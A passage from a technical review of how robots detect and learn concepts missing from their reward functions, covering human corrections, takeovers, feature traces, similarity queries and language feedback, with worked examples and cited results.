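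The warning is also weakest for the kind of robot that supporters of comparisons and demonstrations recommend, one with a large network in place of a feature list. Its rich hypothesis space can explain almost any single push, so it would need much more, and more varied, feedback before its confidence dropped. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem.

### What the moment of a takeover reveals

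When someone presses a stop button, the robot has no push to analyse, so it has to rely on the timing of the press. How much it can infer from the timing depends on why people intervene when they do.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, treat the decision as a weighing of costs. A person compares the value of what they would do themselves with the value of what they expect the robot to do, and steps in if the difference outweighs the effort:

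P(step in) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c),

where c is the cost of intervening and Φ converts a number into a probability, with Φ(0) equal to 50%. In their example, a robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. Suppose the person's own action would be worth 5 and c is 1. If the jar is glass, they might expect the robot's action to be worth only 2, which gives a probability of Φ(2), or about 98%. With a plastic jar and an expected value of 4, it falls to 50%. What counts is the person's prediction, so they may also step in to prevent a mistake the robot was never going to make.

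This model uses only the current situation, but people seem to judge over a longer stretch. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, in 24 training runs. The researchers also trained a reference model to estimate how promising each situation was for completing the task. Compared with the best available action, the robot's next action was hardly worse when people took over than at other times. But in the steps before people took over, progress had stalled or gone backwards.

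A takeover therefore doesn't reliably show exactly where something went wrong. If the user stops the arm as the cup nears a sleeve, the cause may be a turn the arm made two seconds earlier. The result is also hard to apply to missing concepts, because Teegavarapu and colleagues measured progress towards completing the task, and a user who worries about hot coffee may stop a robot that is completing the task perfectly. Their finding describes people who are watching for failure at a known goal. If it holds generally, a takeover during good progress would be more likely to indicate a missing concept, because the known goal doesn't explain it, but the study didn't test this.

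In the experiment with the largest data set on timing, 120 people supervised a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes, and they made 3,585 corrections over 7,435 trials. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used these data to predict when people would step in. A model with seven features of the robot's motion, such as whether it was heading straight for the goal and how consistent its direction was, generally did better than a model with only the usual measure of path efficiency. So people respond to more than one aspect of a motion, and a robot that treats every correction as a complaint about efficiency will misinterpret some of them.

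Wang and colleagues then tested whether the timing of a correction helps to infer the position the person was steering towards. Timing helped when the robot knew only where the person had grasped the arm and the direction in which they had started to move it. The benefit disappeared when the analysis included corrections from the last tenth of the path, and many people waited that long. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because they usually released the arm very close to the goal.

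*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* draws on 876 corrections from the same experiment. A value function trained on the assumption that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse before each takeover was best at predicting when the takeover would come. Shuffling the order of the values made these predictions worse, so the sequence of events before a takeover contains information. Comparing the corrected motion with the motion it replaced worked especially well for inferring the goal. Combining the two sources gave strong results on both tasks, but was not significantly better on either than training on the period before the takeover alone.

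In both analyses of these data, the unknown was a position on a board, and the software's list of candidate positions included the right one. The results therefore show that timing helps a robot choose among hypotheses it already has, but not whether timing would help it notice that the right hypothesis is missing.

In some systems, the robot decides when to request a takeover. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) reports that the timing of these handovers affects how useful the resulting data are for training. But when the robot chooses the timing, it is no longer evidence of what the person disliked. A robot with no concept of a sleeve will ask for help near one only if its monitoring software happens to respond to that situation.

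### What silence reveals

A supervisor's decision not to intervene is also evidence. Supervisors do nothing most of the time, and Korkmaz and Bıyık argue that earlier methods made poor use of these periods. In their model, a person who could easily take over but doesn't signals that the action they expect from the robot is nearly as good as their own. The robot learns from both interventions and non-interventions by training one network to act and another to represent what the person expects it to do.

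This helped a real robot arm learn to put an octagonal block through a matching hole. The arm's initial policy couldn't complete the task. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, it succeeded 80% of the time, while other methods that learn by imitating takeovers barely improved. In a study with ten people, the model also predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained only to classify them.

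Silence is less reliable when people expect little of the robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise the same shape-placing task with a robot that planned to succeed in either 25% or 75% of trials. People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent robot (p < 0.0001) and to give unnecessary ones to the competent robot (p = 0.0171). The researchers had expected the opposite, with people trusting the competent robot too much to notice its errors and correcting the incompetent one needlessly.

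Interventions may fail to reveal missing concepts. A robot that lacks several concepts will often behave badly, and its users may respond by correcting it less. If the robot treats their silence as approval, it will become more confident in a reward function that people have merely given up on correcting. When intervening takes a lot of effort (a high c in the formula), people also stay silent, whatever they think of the robot. For example, a user who would have to cross the room to reach the stop button may tolerate coffee near their sleeve.

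### From a warning to a concept

Corrections and interventions are better suited to detection than to the other three steps of repair. They do much less to identify the missing concept. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) notes that a push that moves the arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the table's edge, lengthen its path and change its posture. The person might have meant any of these.

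Ngui and colleagues tested a case in which a cup stood next to the laptop and only the laptop mattered. Their input was feature traces, which are richer than a single push because they lead from a place where the problem is severe to a place where it is absent. None of the four models they tried learned from traces of the arm's movement that only the laptop should be avoided, and all of them marked the whole area around the two objects as bad. The researchers then kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop away from it, so that only the laptop could explain the change. One of the four models then learned something close to the correct feature.

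Ngui and colleagues produced all the traces themselves, so the result shows what information each kind of input contains, not what ordinary users would do. It still suggests that the problem is the arm movements themselves and that collecting more of them in the same scene wouldn't help. Users can't express some preferences through arm movements at all. For example, a user may care how far a cup on the table is from the laptop, but moving an empty arm doesn't change that distance.

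A stop identifies even less, because it has no direction. A takeover has a direction, but people's movements are only a rough guide to what they want. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that actions during takeovers scored worse under their reference model than actions in full demonstrations given with the same kind of robot control. The takeover actions often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. Bobu and colleagues' test counts inefficient movement as a sign that something is missing, so it would be prone to false alarms with such users.

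For this reason, Teegavarapu and colleagues use takeovers as hints about where to explore, and the robot still learns from whether it completes the task. Their method succeeded 50% of the time at putting a bottle into a backpack's side pocket and 70% of the time at pouring coffee beans from a test tube, compared with 0% and 30% for the strongest alternative method. These gains are large, but the researchers could already define and score success on both tasks. A robot can learn to do such a task well from takeovers without acquiring any new concept of what its user cares about.

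Corrections and interventions usually supply too little data to ground a concept. One push shows how a robot's arm should move in one place, and Bobu and colleagues noted in 2018 that a single correction is very little evidence when so many features could be missing. A robot that has detected a gap can ask for feature traces, which give it a series of examples.

Once the robot has the concept, corrections become useful again for judging how much weight to give it. Ngui and colleagues suggest that when a correction ends at the limit of what a person will accept, it reveals how much the preference matters relative to the effort of moving. If the user pushes the cup out to 40 centimetres from their body and lets go, another centimetre was apparently not worth the effort. Pressing the stop button also marks a limit, but a less exact one. If people wait for trouble to build up before they act,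 the cup will be closer to the sleeve when they press the button than when they began to mind.

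## The view that the agent must ask to be taught the concept

On this view, a robot that suspects it is missing a concept should ask for input about that concept alone instead of waiting for more pushes and demonstrations. Whatever a person does during a task reflects all of their concerns at once. When the user who wants coffee kept away from them guides the cup around their body, the path also depends on how much they care about the laptop and whether they are in a hurry. With only this kind of feedback, the robot would have to work out from the same few movements both what the user is paying attention to and how they trade it off against everything else. After being taught the concept, the robot can return to ordinary feedback to learn how much weight the user gives the concept.

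### Why a perfect teacher can mislead

Haug and colleagues give this argument a formal basis. They describe a learner's worldview as a matrix A, which converts the full list of features into whatever the learner observes. Some changes in the features are invisible to the learner, namely every v for which Av = 0. In this notation, the teaching risk introduced earlier is

ρ = max w · v, over every invisible v of length at most one,

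where w is the true weight vector, scaled to length one. It is the most that an invisible change of a given size can add to the true reward.

Suppose the user gives laptop distance a weight of 0.6 and body distance a weight of 0.8, and the learner observes only laptop distance. Then A is (1, 0), the invisible direction is (0, 1) and the risk is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. For a learner that observes only body distance, the risk is 0.6. A learner with a single sensor that reports the sum of the two distances has A = (1, 1). It can't detect a change that raises one distance and lowers the other by the same amount, but such a change barely changes this user's reward, so the risk is 0.14. The risk depends on how much the user's reward varies along the invisible direction, not on how many features the learner lacks.

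Demonstrations leave A as it is, so they can't lower the risk, and very good ones can lead to worse results. In the strip of five cells described earlier, a perfect teacher earns 0.75 per step in the long run, but a learner that copies this at the wrong end earns −0.75. With a learner like this, it is safer for the teacher to deliberately demonstrate mediocre behaviour, such as moving between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour. The teacher then earns only 0.25, but the learner can do no worse than −0.25.

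Haug and colleagues also prove that when the risk is above zero, the best behaviour looks like a mistake to the learner. Suppose the laptop and body distances that the arm can achieve form a disc of radius one. The user with weights (0.6, 0.8) chooses the point (0.6, 0.8), but the learner sees only the laptop distance, 0.6. Judged on that alone, the user should have chosen 1 if laptop distance were good and −1 if it were bad, so no weight on laptop distance explains the choice. This is a theoretical reason to expect low situational confidence when a concept is missing. But the proof needs a smooth range of options. With only three paths to choose from, the coffee robot could explain the detour by giving its known features the wrong weights.

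Because demonstrations alone give no general guarantee, their algorithm, TRGREEDY, teaches features first. In each round, the teacher looks through a fixed list of teachable features and adds the one that lowers the risk most to the learner's worldview. The learner then imitates the demonstrations again. The list has to be limited, because a teacher who could convey any feature would convey the true reward. In simulated grids with 100 true features and 70 randomly generated teachable ones, learners did clearly better with TRGREEDY than with features in random order, and almost as well as with a much slower method that tried every candidate. The theoretical bound is pessimistic, since many learners did well despite a high risk, especially when distant rewards counted nearly as much as immediate ones.

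In these simulations, teaching a feature takes one step, after which the learner can detect it. The teacher must also know the true weights and what the learner can detect, which an ordinary user couldn't write down.

### Teaching a concept by moving the robot

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) gives such a user a way to teach a feature. When a push leaves the robot with low situational confidence, the robot asks for feature traces. The user places the cup in front of their chest, where the concept "close to my body" is strongest, and moves the arm away until they feel comfortable. They repeat this from different heights and in different directions. A trace only has to run from where the concept is strong to where it is weak, so it doesn't have to be a good way to carry coffee or lead anywhere useful.

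A small neural network φ then learns to turn the raw positions of the arm and the objects into a single number, which should fall along every trace. The model gives the probability that the concept is stronger in situation s than in situation s′ as

P(s over s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options, with a feature value in place of the reward. If three points along a trace have the values 2, 1 and 0, the model gives a 73% probability that the concept is stronger at the first point than at the second, and an 88% probability that it is stronger at the first than at the third. Training adjusts the network to make the order in the traces as probable as possible.

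Every pair of points on a trace is an example, so a trace with 31 points gives 465 ordered pairs, and ten such traces give 4,650. Order alone doesn't put the traces on a common scale, though, since the values could fall from 10 to 8 on one trace and from 3 to 1 on another. The software therefore also pairs the starting points of different traces, and their end points, and trains the network to give the two points in each of these pairs equal values.

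The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero. It then goes back to the push it couldn't explain, works out which feature the push changed most (normally the new one) and adjusts that feature's weight. The original correction thus supplies the weight once the robot has the concept.

### Traces against demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues compared this method, FERL, with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a network learns the whole reward from demonstrations and raw positions. In each of three tasks, a robot arm had two known features and lacked a third. The missing feature was distance to the laptop, distance to the table, or a personal space that extended farther in front of a person than to their sides. The true reward weighted the missing feature and one known feature equally and ignored the other known feature, whether the cup was upright. The network also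 received the known features.

The researchers supplied all the data themselves and chose demonstrations to be as informative as possible. Demonstrations averaged 61 recorded states, while traces averaged 39 according to the 2021 paper and 31 according to the 2022 paper. The researchers compared the learned and true rewards at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach. FERL was more accurate than the network at every amount of data, up to ten traces or demonstrations (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). FERL's error kept falling as traces were added, but the network's error showed no such trend with more demonstrations. On 100 random pairs of start and goal positions, FERL's paths also scored better under the true reward (F(1,596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001).

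One likely reason is that traces include positions that good demonstrations avoid. Traces about a laptop start with the coffee held over it. Nobody who wants to protect the laptop would demonstrate that, so a network trained on demonstrations has to extrapolate the reward there.

In the 2022 extension, Bobu and colleagues had the robot start with no features. FERL received up to ten traces and one demonstration per feature, while the network received up to ten demonstrations per feature. When the reward depended only on distance to the table, the network eventually learned it well. When the reward depended on two or three features, FERL's learned rewards were more accurate than the network's. The difference in the resulting behaviour was significant only after the researchers left out the one-feature task.

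Twelve people with technical backgrounds then tried the method, using a mouse to drag a simulated arm because of the pandemic. After practising on another feature, each gave ten traces for each of the three features. The features they taught were far more accurate than untrained networks (p < 0.0001) and not significantly worse than features the researchers taught in the same simulator (p = 0.096). When one feature was missing, the participants' features led to more accurate rewards than deep inverse reinforcement learning from the researchers' demonstrations on a real arm (F(1,62) = 41.2, p < 0.0001). The researchers supplied the corrections that set the weights, so the study tests how well novices can ground a concept, not whether they can teach a whole reward.

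The advantage disappeared when the robot had to build a reward entirely from the participants' features. Errors in several features add up, and a badly learned feature causes errors in every later task that uses it. Bobu and colleagues also found it hard to train on raw positions and orientations together, because the network picked up accidental correlations between them, so they trained each feature on one or the other. Teaching missing features separately is not always better, either. In simulation, the network that Mehta and Losey trained on ordinary feedback did better than a method that did this.

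Comparisons can also isolate a concept if the question names it. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) studies features whose importance depends on the situation, such as distance to a stove, which matters only when the stove is hot. The robot shows the user two situations and asks which one better respects the stove distance, or whether they are equal. The user can ignore everything else in the scene. A network learns from the answers to reshape the feature, so that every distance from a cold stove gets the same value. In simulation, robots trained this way then needed about a tenth as many ordinary comparisons to learn a reward as robots that had first asked the same number of questions about general preferences. This method repairs a concept that the robot grounds badly, but it can't introduce one that the robot has no name for.

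### Asking what is alike

People can't always divide what they care about into separate features. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a question that doesn't require them to name any. The robot shows a person three motions, and the person picks the two that are most similar. The person may judge two motions similar because both keep a cup low and far from a laptop, even if the arm bends in different places.

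A network turns each motion into a short list of numbers, and training moves similar motions closer together. If the person picks motions a and b over c, the network pays a penalty of

max(d(a,b) − d(a,c) + m, 0) + max(d(a,b) − d(b,c) + m, 0),

where d is the squared distance between two lists and m is a margin. With a margin of 1, a distance of 2 between a and b, and distances of 2.5 from each of them to c, the penalty is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. It reaches zero once c is at least 1 farther from both than they are from each other.

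Asking users which paths are similar can reveal concepts that asking which path they prefer does not. A user who doesn't mind today whether the cup passes near the laptop will choose between two paths on other grounds, so the robot learns nothing about the laptop from that choice. The same user may still see a path over the laptop as a different kind of path from one that avoids it.

In simulations with four hidden features, Bobu and colleagues tested how well a linear function of a network's numbers could recover them. With enough answers, up to 1,000, networks trained on similarity did better than networks trained on the same number of preferences. Untrained random networks also often did better than the preference-trained ones, probably because the preference-trained networks had learned properties that were only coincidentally correlated with the preferred motions. This is evidence against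 relying on preference comparisons to create features, at least at this scale. But with only 100 answers, similarity training on its own was no better than a random network for learning rewards with the simulated arm.

The researchers then trained a network on the pooled judgements of ten people, who each answered 100 similarity questions. It recovered the two relevant features about twice as well as a random network. It also helped predict people's preferences (p = 0.025), even when their own judgements were left out of the training (p = 0.043). The study didn't include a network trained on people's preferences, so it doesn't show that similarity questions work better than preference comparisons with real users. Some participants also found it hard to judge similarity when both features changed, and may have relied on the feature that mattered more to them.

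### Choosing triples that known features can't explain

The features people name depend heavily on which items they are shown. Zou, Chaudhuri and Kalai (2015), in *Crowdsourcing Feature Discovery via Adaptively Chosen Comparisons*, asked people to name something that two of three items share and the third lacks. When the three items were chosen at random, people kept naming the same obvious features. For videos of American Sign Language signs, 60% of the answers were about whether the signer used one hand or two.

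As soon as someone names a feature, their adaptive method asks people to label every item for it. From then on, it shows only triples that no known feature splits two against one. Once "male" and "female" have been named, for example, it shows three women or three men, so people have to name a different feature.

The adaptive method can need far fewer questions than a set fixed in advance. Suppose there are M independent features, each present in half of an unlimited supply of items. The probability that exactly two items in a random triple have a given feature is 3 × (1/2)² × (1/2) = 3/8. The adaptive method therefore needs at most 8M/3 questions on average, or about 53 for 20 features. If the triples are fixed in advance and everyone names the most obvious feature that fits, the least obvious feature comes up only when no other fits. The average is then at least (8/5)^(M−1) questions, or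 about 7,600 for 20 features. If the features instead form a tree in which every branch splits in two, such as animal, mammal and bird, the adaptive method needs exactly M questions, while any fixed set needs at least M²/12 to have an even chance of finding every feature.

Zou and colleagues tested the method with online workers on three collections of 100 items. The table gives the number of distinct, informative features after 35 questions, averaged over two runs.

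| Method | Signs | Faces | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive triples | 24.5 | 25.3 | 19 |
| Random triples | 12.5 | 18.7 | 14 |
| Adaptive pairs | 11.5 | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| Tagging single items | 9 | 13 | 12 |

Asking about pairs worked badly because a few good features soon distinguished the two items in every pair, which left nothing to ask. With triples, the method could keep finding features that several items share.

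This rule also offers a way around the problem that a robot places no value on the question that would reveal the concept it is missing. A robot that looks for items its known features can't tell apart would seek out paths that differ only in body distance, though the paths available to it would still have to include such paths.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Traces focus the person's attention on one concept, but the arm's movement can still change several things at once, as it did in the scene with a cup beside a laptop. Ngui and colleagues propose environment edits, which avoid this problem. The software replays the same arm motion while the person edits the scene until the motion becomes acceptable.

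| What the person does | Arm to laptop | Arm to cup | Arm's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drags the arm away | Farther | Farther | Changed |
| Moves the laptop away | Farther | Same | Same |

The person works in extended reality, with a virtual robot, so they can start from a bad situation without spilling anything.

The robot can use the edit only if its input describes the scene suitably. The one model that learned something close to the right feature in the ambiguous scene represents each object by its position relative to the robot's hand. For this model, moving the laptop to the left is the same as moving the hand to the right, except that the cup stays where it was. FERL's original network couldn't connect the feature with the laptop. Two models that learned the relations between objects marked too wide an area as bad. They had the same fault in a simpler, unambiguous scene, where all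 four models had learned the feature from arm traces.

In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when it was carrying an open cup. Ngui and colleagues gave it ordinary arm traces with an open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed one. The feature should stay constant along the "no preference" traces. FERL's network had no information about the cup, so it learned the same feature for both. The two models that learned relations for themselves had almost no error for the closed cup.

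These models could do this because the researchers had already listed "open" among each object's attributes, along with others such as "fragile" and "hot". A user who cares whether the cup belonged to their grandmother would face a similar gap, this time in the list of attributes. Edits can also be ambiguous, since moving the laptop away from the arm may bring it closer to the table's edge.

### What asking costs and presupposes

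Ten traces per concept are easy enough to provide, but hundreds of similarity judgements are a lot to ask of one person. Bobu and colleagues suggest spreading the work over many users, but this saves effort only where people share a concept. In the study by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, only six of the twelve participants roughly agreed on how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person. The other six described five different versions.

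A robot can also learn more from each answer. In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021) had people teach spatial concepts such as "near" and "above" in a simulator. The robot first learned a simple version of a concept from the objects' exact positions and sizes, which takes few answers. It then used this version to label 80,000 simulated scenes without human help, and trained a second network on them to recognise the concept from camera data.

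That method also suits some concepts that traces handle badly. Learning from a trace relies on the concept fading steadily along a path, which works for distance but not for a rule such as "never over the rug", where nothing changes until the cup crosses the edge. People can instead answer yes or no about single scenes. Random scenes rarely show one object above another, so the robot also asks about scenes it is unsure of and variations on the rare positive examples. For concepts that don't run smoothly from their highest value to their lowest, FERL lets people rate the concept's strength at each end of a trace as a percentage. Neither method helps much with a concept like comfort, because the user may not know which movements or scenes would show it.

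The most serious difficulty is knowing that there is something to ask about. FERL asks only when its situational confidence is low, so it asks needlessly when that test gives a false alarm and fails to ask when the test misses a problem. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) relaxes Haug and colleagues' assumption that the teacher knows what the learner sees. Its simulated teacher considers one learner with all the features and others that each lack a different one, but the teacher still needs the complete list of features. More recent methods for asking targeted questions, such as those in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) and Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), concern features that the robot already represents but people have neglected to show.

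The experiments with people don't address this difficulty, because the researchers told participants which features to teach or pay attention to. Bobu and colleagues argue that someone who has just corrected a robot knows what they were correcting. That is plausible when the robot held a cup too close to the body, but less so when the user only felt that the motion was wrong. Triples don't need an alarm or a user who knows what is missing, but they reveal whatever features people notice. In Zou and colleagues' study, workers found about 25 features of faces in 35 questions, and a robot would still have to learn which of them its user cares about.

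## The view that language is the best way to name the concept

In the experiment with triples, people revealed new features by naming them. Supporters of the fourth view think a robot's user can do this without a specially chosen set of items, by watching the robot make a mistake and saying what is wrong. Similarly, someone critiquing a language model's answer could name a fault that a low score would only penalise.

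The argument for language is that a sentence can specify what a demonstration leaves ambiguous. If the user guides the arm around their laptop, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Masked IRL*, the robot could conclude that the user wants it to avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, do both, or move in curves. Saying "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" resolves the ambiguity. It also gives a reason, from which a listener can infer that the user would object to coffee near a phone but not near a wooden bowl. No path could convey that distinction if the laptop were the only object on the table.

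A sentence can also identify what matters when movement can't. When a cup stood next to the laptop, traces of the arm's movement couldn't show which of the two objects mattered, but the word "laptop" identifies it.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* therefore proposes FLEX, a method that chooses features based on language and sets their weights from demonstrations.

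### From a sentence to a feature

A robot's list of features can lack something relevant, contain something irrelevant, or define something too narrowly. FLEX has one operation for each fault. The user watches the robot and then types a comment. A language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) receives this comment and any earlier ones, along with the task, a description of the scene and the robot's current features.

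Suppose the coffee robot's only feature, left over from an earlier request, is distance to a wooden bowl, and the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

In the first operation, ADD, the language model judges whether the existing features cover the comment. If they do, it adds nothing. Here they don't, so it proposes "distance to laptop" and, in a second query, writes a short program to compute it. The check for coverage serves a similar purpose to situational confidence, but it compares the robot's features with the meaning of a sentence rather than the direction of a push.

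The program follows a template. At each time step, it looks up the laptop's position, measures the horizontal distance from the robot's hand, and, if that distance is less than 0.4, adds the difference to the feature's value. If the hand is at distances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in three successive steps, the feature's value is 0 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. Because the program looks up the position each time, it still works after somebody moves the laptop.

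In the next step, GENERALIZE, the language model states the purpose behind the comment in a sentence or two, then checks whether any feature should cover more objects. The scene description lists each object's properties. In one example, the laptop is "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and a phone is "lightweight", "metal" and "electronic". They share two properties, but only "electronic" is relevant to a worry about spilled coffee, so the feature becomes distance to electronic devices.

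Finally, MASK checks the features one at a time and removes any that the robot doesn't need to compute its reward. Here it removes the bowl. This step comes last so that it checks the features in their final form.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations, using the Boltzmann model. FLEX learns nothing about weights from the user's words. If the user says "Stay *even further* away from the laptop", they are mostly complaining about a weight, and FLEX ignores that part of the message.

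### How well the edits worked

The first experiment used small simulated grids. In one version, the user said "Don't burn yourself on the stove" and wanted the robot to avoid all sources of heat, including a kettle, while a fridge didn't matter. In each of seven scenarios, the robot started with a faulty list of features that needed a different combination of edits.

FLEX was compared with three other methods. The first, ALGAE, which Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, only adds features. The second starts with an exhaustive list of features and only masks them. The third prompts the language model once for a complete new list. In the table, 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst.

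| Edits needed | Add only (ALGAE) | Mask only | Single prompt | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add, generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add, mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask, generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

In the first row, the plain concept gap, the single prompt scored only 0.64, although it used the same language model and the same comment as FLEX. The right words were therefore not enough, and the result depended heavily on how the software broke the problem down. When the researchers ran each operation separately in 105 trials, ADD, which fills gaps, was the least reliable, even in scenes with only a few objects. It made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time, compared with 5.7% for GENERALIZE and 3.8% for MASK.

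A second experiment gave a simulated arm sequences of five comments, with objects appearing and disappearing between comments. In the coffee sequence, the user first sees only a bowl and mistakenly says "Go near the bowl." A laptop then appears, and the user asks the robot not to spill on it. Next the bowl overlaps with the laptop, the two features pull the arm in different directions, and the user tells the robot to ignore the bowl.

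In the fourth stage, a phone overlaps with the laptop. A robot that represents only the laptop avoids both, and the user says "Good, don't spill on my laptop." In the fifth stage, the laptop is gone, and the same robot carries coffee over the phone. Critiques share this weakness with pushes, because people complain about behaviour they can see, and a robot can behave well while missing a concept.

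FLEX learned the true reward after one or two comments and kept its high scores in earlier and later stages. The competing methods needed more comments and got worse as they collected irrelevant features.

Twelve people then tried FLEX, ALGAE and the masking method, each with a five-stage task. They watched the robot's path and a goal path, and typed comments to bring the robot's path closer to the goal path. They rated FLEX above ALGAE for doing the task as they wanted (p = 0.035), understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). Between FLEX and the masking method, only the difference in understanding was significant (p = 0.031). The researchers later combined these comments with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the reward by the end of each sequence.

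The study shows that FLEX can handle ordinary wording. It gives less evidence about whether people can work out for themselves what a robot is missing, because the goal path showed participants what to ask for.

### Words against demonstrations

Every method in these experiments received the user's comments as well as demonstrations. The results therefore show how best to use comments to edit a list of features. They don't show that comments specify features better than demonstrations do, a claim the paper supports only by argument.

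The original ALGAE experiments come closer to a test. The person gave demonstrations without speaking. The robot computed the best path under its current reward, and a language model compared this path with the demonstration. The model received a description of the scene and was told which path was correct. It then had to name one feature that explained the difference and write a program for it. The robot relearned its weights and repeated the process if its new path still fell short.

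Peng, Li and colleagues compared this with two simpler approaches. In one, the robot learned a reward from the demonstrations and the raw numbers describing the scene. In the other, the language model generated both the features and their weights from the task description, without demonstrations. The table gives the scores for an arm carrying coffee to a new goal, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Missing feature | Random path | Demonstrations alone | Language model alone | ALGAE |
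|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Distance to table | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Cup's orientation | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Distance to person | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Demonstrations alone did no better than choosing paths at random. This was a hard test, because each time step contained 97 numbers and the robot had few demonstrations from which to learn which ones mattered. The same kind of data became useful when a language model proposed features.

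The last row is the coffee-shy user's problem, where the demonstrations added nothing to what the language model could infer from the description it was given. That description included an arm carrying a fragile cup that might slip, with a person and a laptop nearby. The model inferred that the cup should stay away from the person, as most people would guess.

These results support the idea that knowledge expressed in language helps identify a missing concept. But that knowledge came from the language model's training, and no user described what they wanted. ALGAE also had an advantage that a real robot wouldn't have, because the software used the true features to decide whether the robot had found everything. On a four-legged robot with an arm, where the scenes were more cluttered, ALGAE's lead over the language model alone was larger than in simulation. The language model alone included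 irrelevant features, such as the robot's position relative to every object in the room.

*Masked IRL* combines words and demonstrations differently. The robot's input is 19 numbers that describe the position and rotation of its hand and the positions of the person, laptop and table. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks which numbers are relevant. During training, the software adds random noise to each of the other numbers and penalises the reward network if its output changes. If noise in the person's position changes the reward from 2 to 1.5, for example, the penalty is 0.5.

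In simulation, a network that simply took the instruction as an extra input needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations as a network trained this way to reach the same accuracy. Both networks received the instruction, so this result also compares ways of using language.

Hwang and colleagues also found that demonstrations can clarify words. They shortened instructions to "Stay away", with no object, or to "Table", with no verb. A language model compared the accompanying demonstration with the shortest path and listed possible meanings, which included the right one 76.4% of the time. In tests on new preferences, every method did better with the clarified instructions than with the vague ones.

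None of these experiments directly compared people who described a missing feature with people who demonstrated it, given the same amount of time and the same learner.

### What people leave unsaid

When someone explains a choice, what they don't mention is evidence too. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which of two options they prefer and which features mattered, and treat every feature a person leaves out as irrelevant to that choice. If a feature is irrelevant, swapping the two options' values for it wouldn't change the person's choice, so each possible swap yields another comparison without another question to the person.

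Suppose the coffee robot shows its user two paths.

| Path | Speed | Table distance | Laptop distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The user prefers A. From this alone, the robot learns that 2w₃ ≥ w₁ + w₂, which rules out half of the possible weights. If the user adds "because it stays away from the laptop", the software can exchange the two speeds, the two table distances, or both. That gives three more comparisons, and all four together require

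2w₃ ≥ |w₁| + |w₂|.

Only 23% of the possible weights satisfy this. The short explanation has roughly halved what remained.

In simulated experiments, people chose between mushrooms with six features, such as colour, shape and smell. The method needed fewer examples than ordinary comparisons to learn accurate rewards. Its advantage was greatest when only one feature mattered, because people could then leave the most features unmentioned. It also outperformed ordinary comparisons when given real descriptions of flight preferences, which GPT-4 matched to a list of eight features.

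Thirty-six people then did the mushroom task in three groups of twelve. They followed reward functions the researchers gave them, and the learned rewards showed the same pattern as in simulation. People who described the important features didn't take significantly longer than people who only made comparisons (p = 0.41), whereas people who stated a preference about each feature did (p = 0.03). With so few people in each group, the first result is weak evidence that describing features takes no extra time.

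The method can go wrong when people give incomplete explanations. If the user strongly dislikes speed but mentions only the laptop, some of the extra comparisons will be false.

The method also generates contradictory comparisons when a concept is missing. Suppose the user prefers A "because it stays away from me", and the robot has no feature for this. All three known features then count as unmentioned. Exchanging all of them turns A into B, so the software would generate a comparison that contradicts the user's. Only zero weights on all three features satisfy the full set of comparisons. This would make the robot less likely to draw a false conclusion about speed or laptops, and the contradiction could serve as a warning. But the robot would still have no way to measure distance to the user. Peng, Sun and colleagues assume that software can match people's words to features the agent already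 has, and they acknowledge that this is hard in practice.

### A guessing game with hints

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical answer to how much faster an agent can learn from words than from scores. The agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a comment, but never sees the reward. It has a set of hypotheses, each assigning a reward to every action. It also has a verifier, a function that returns zero if a hypothesis is consistent with a comment and a larger number if the two conflict.

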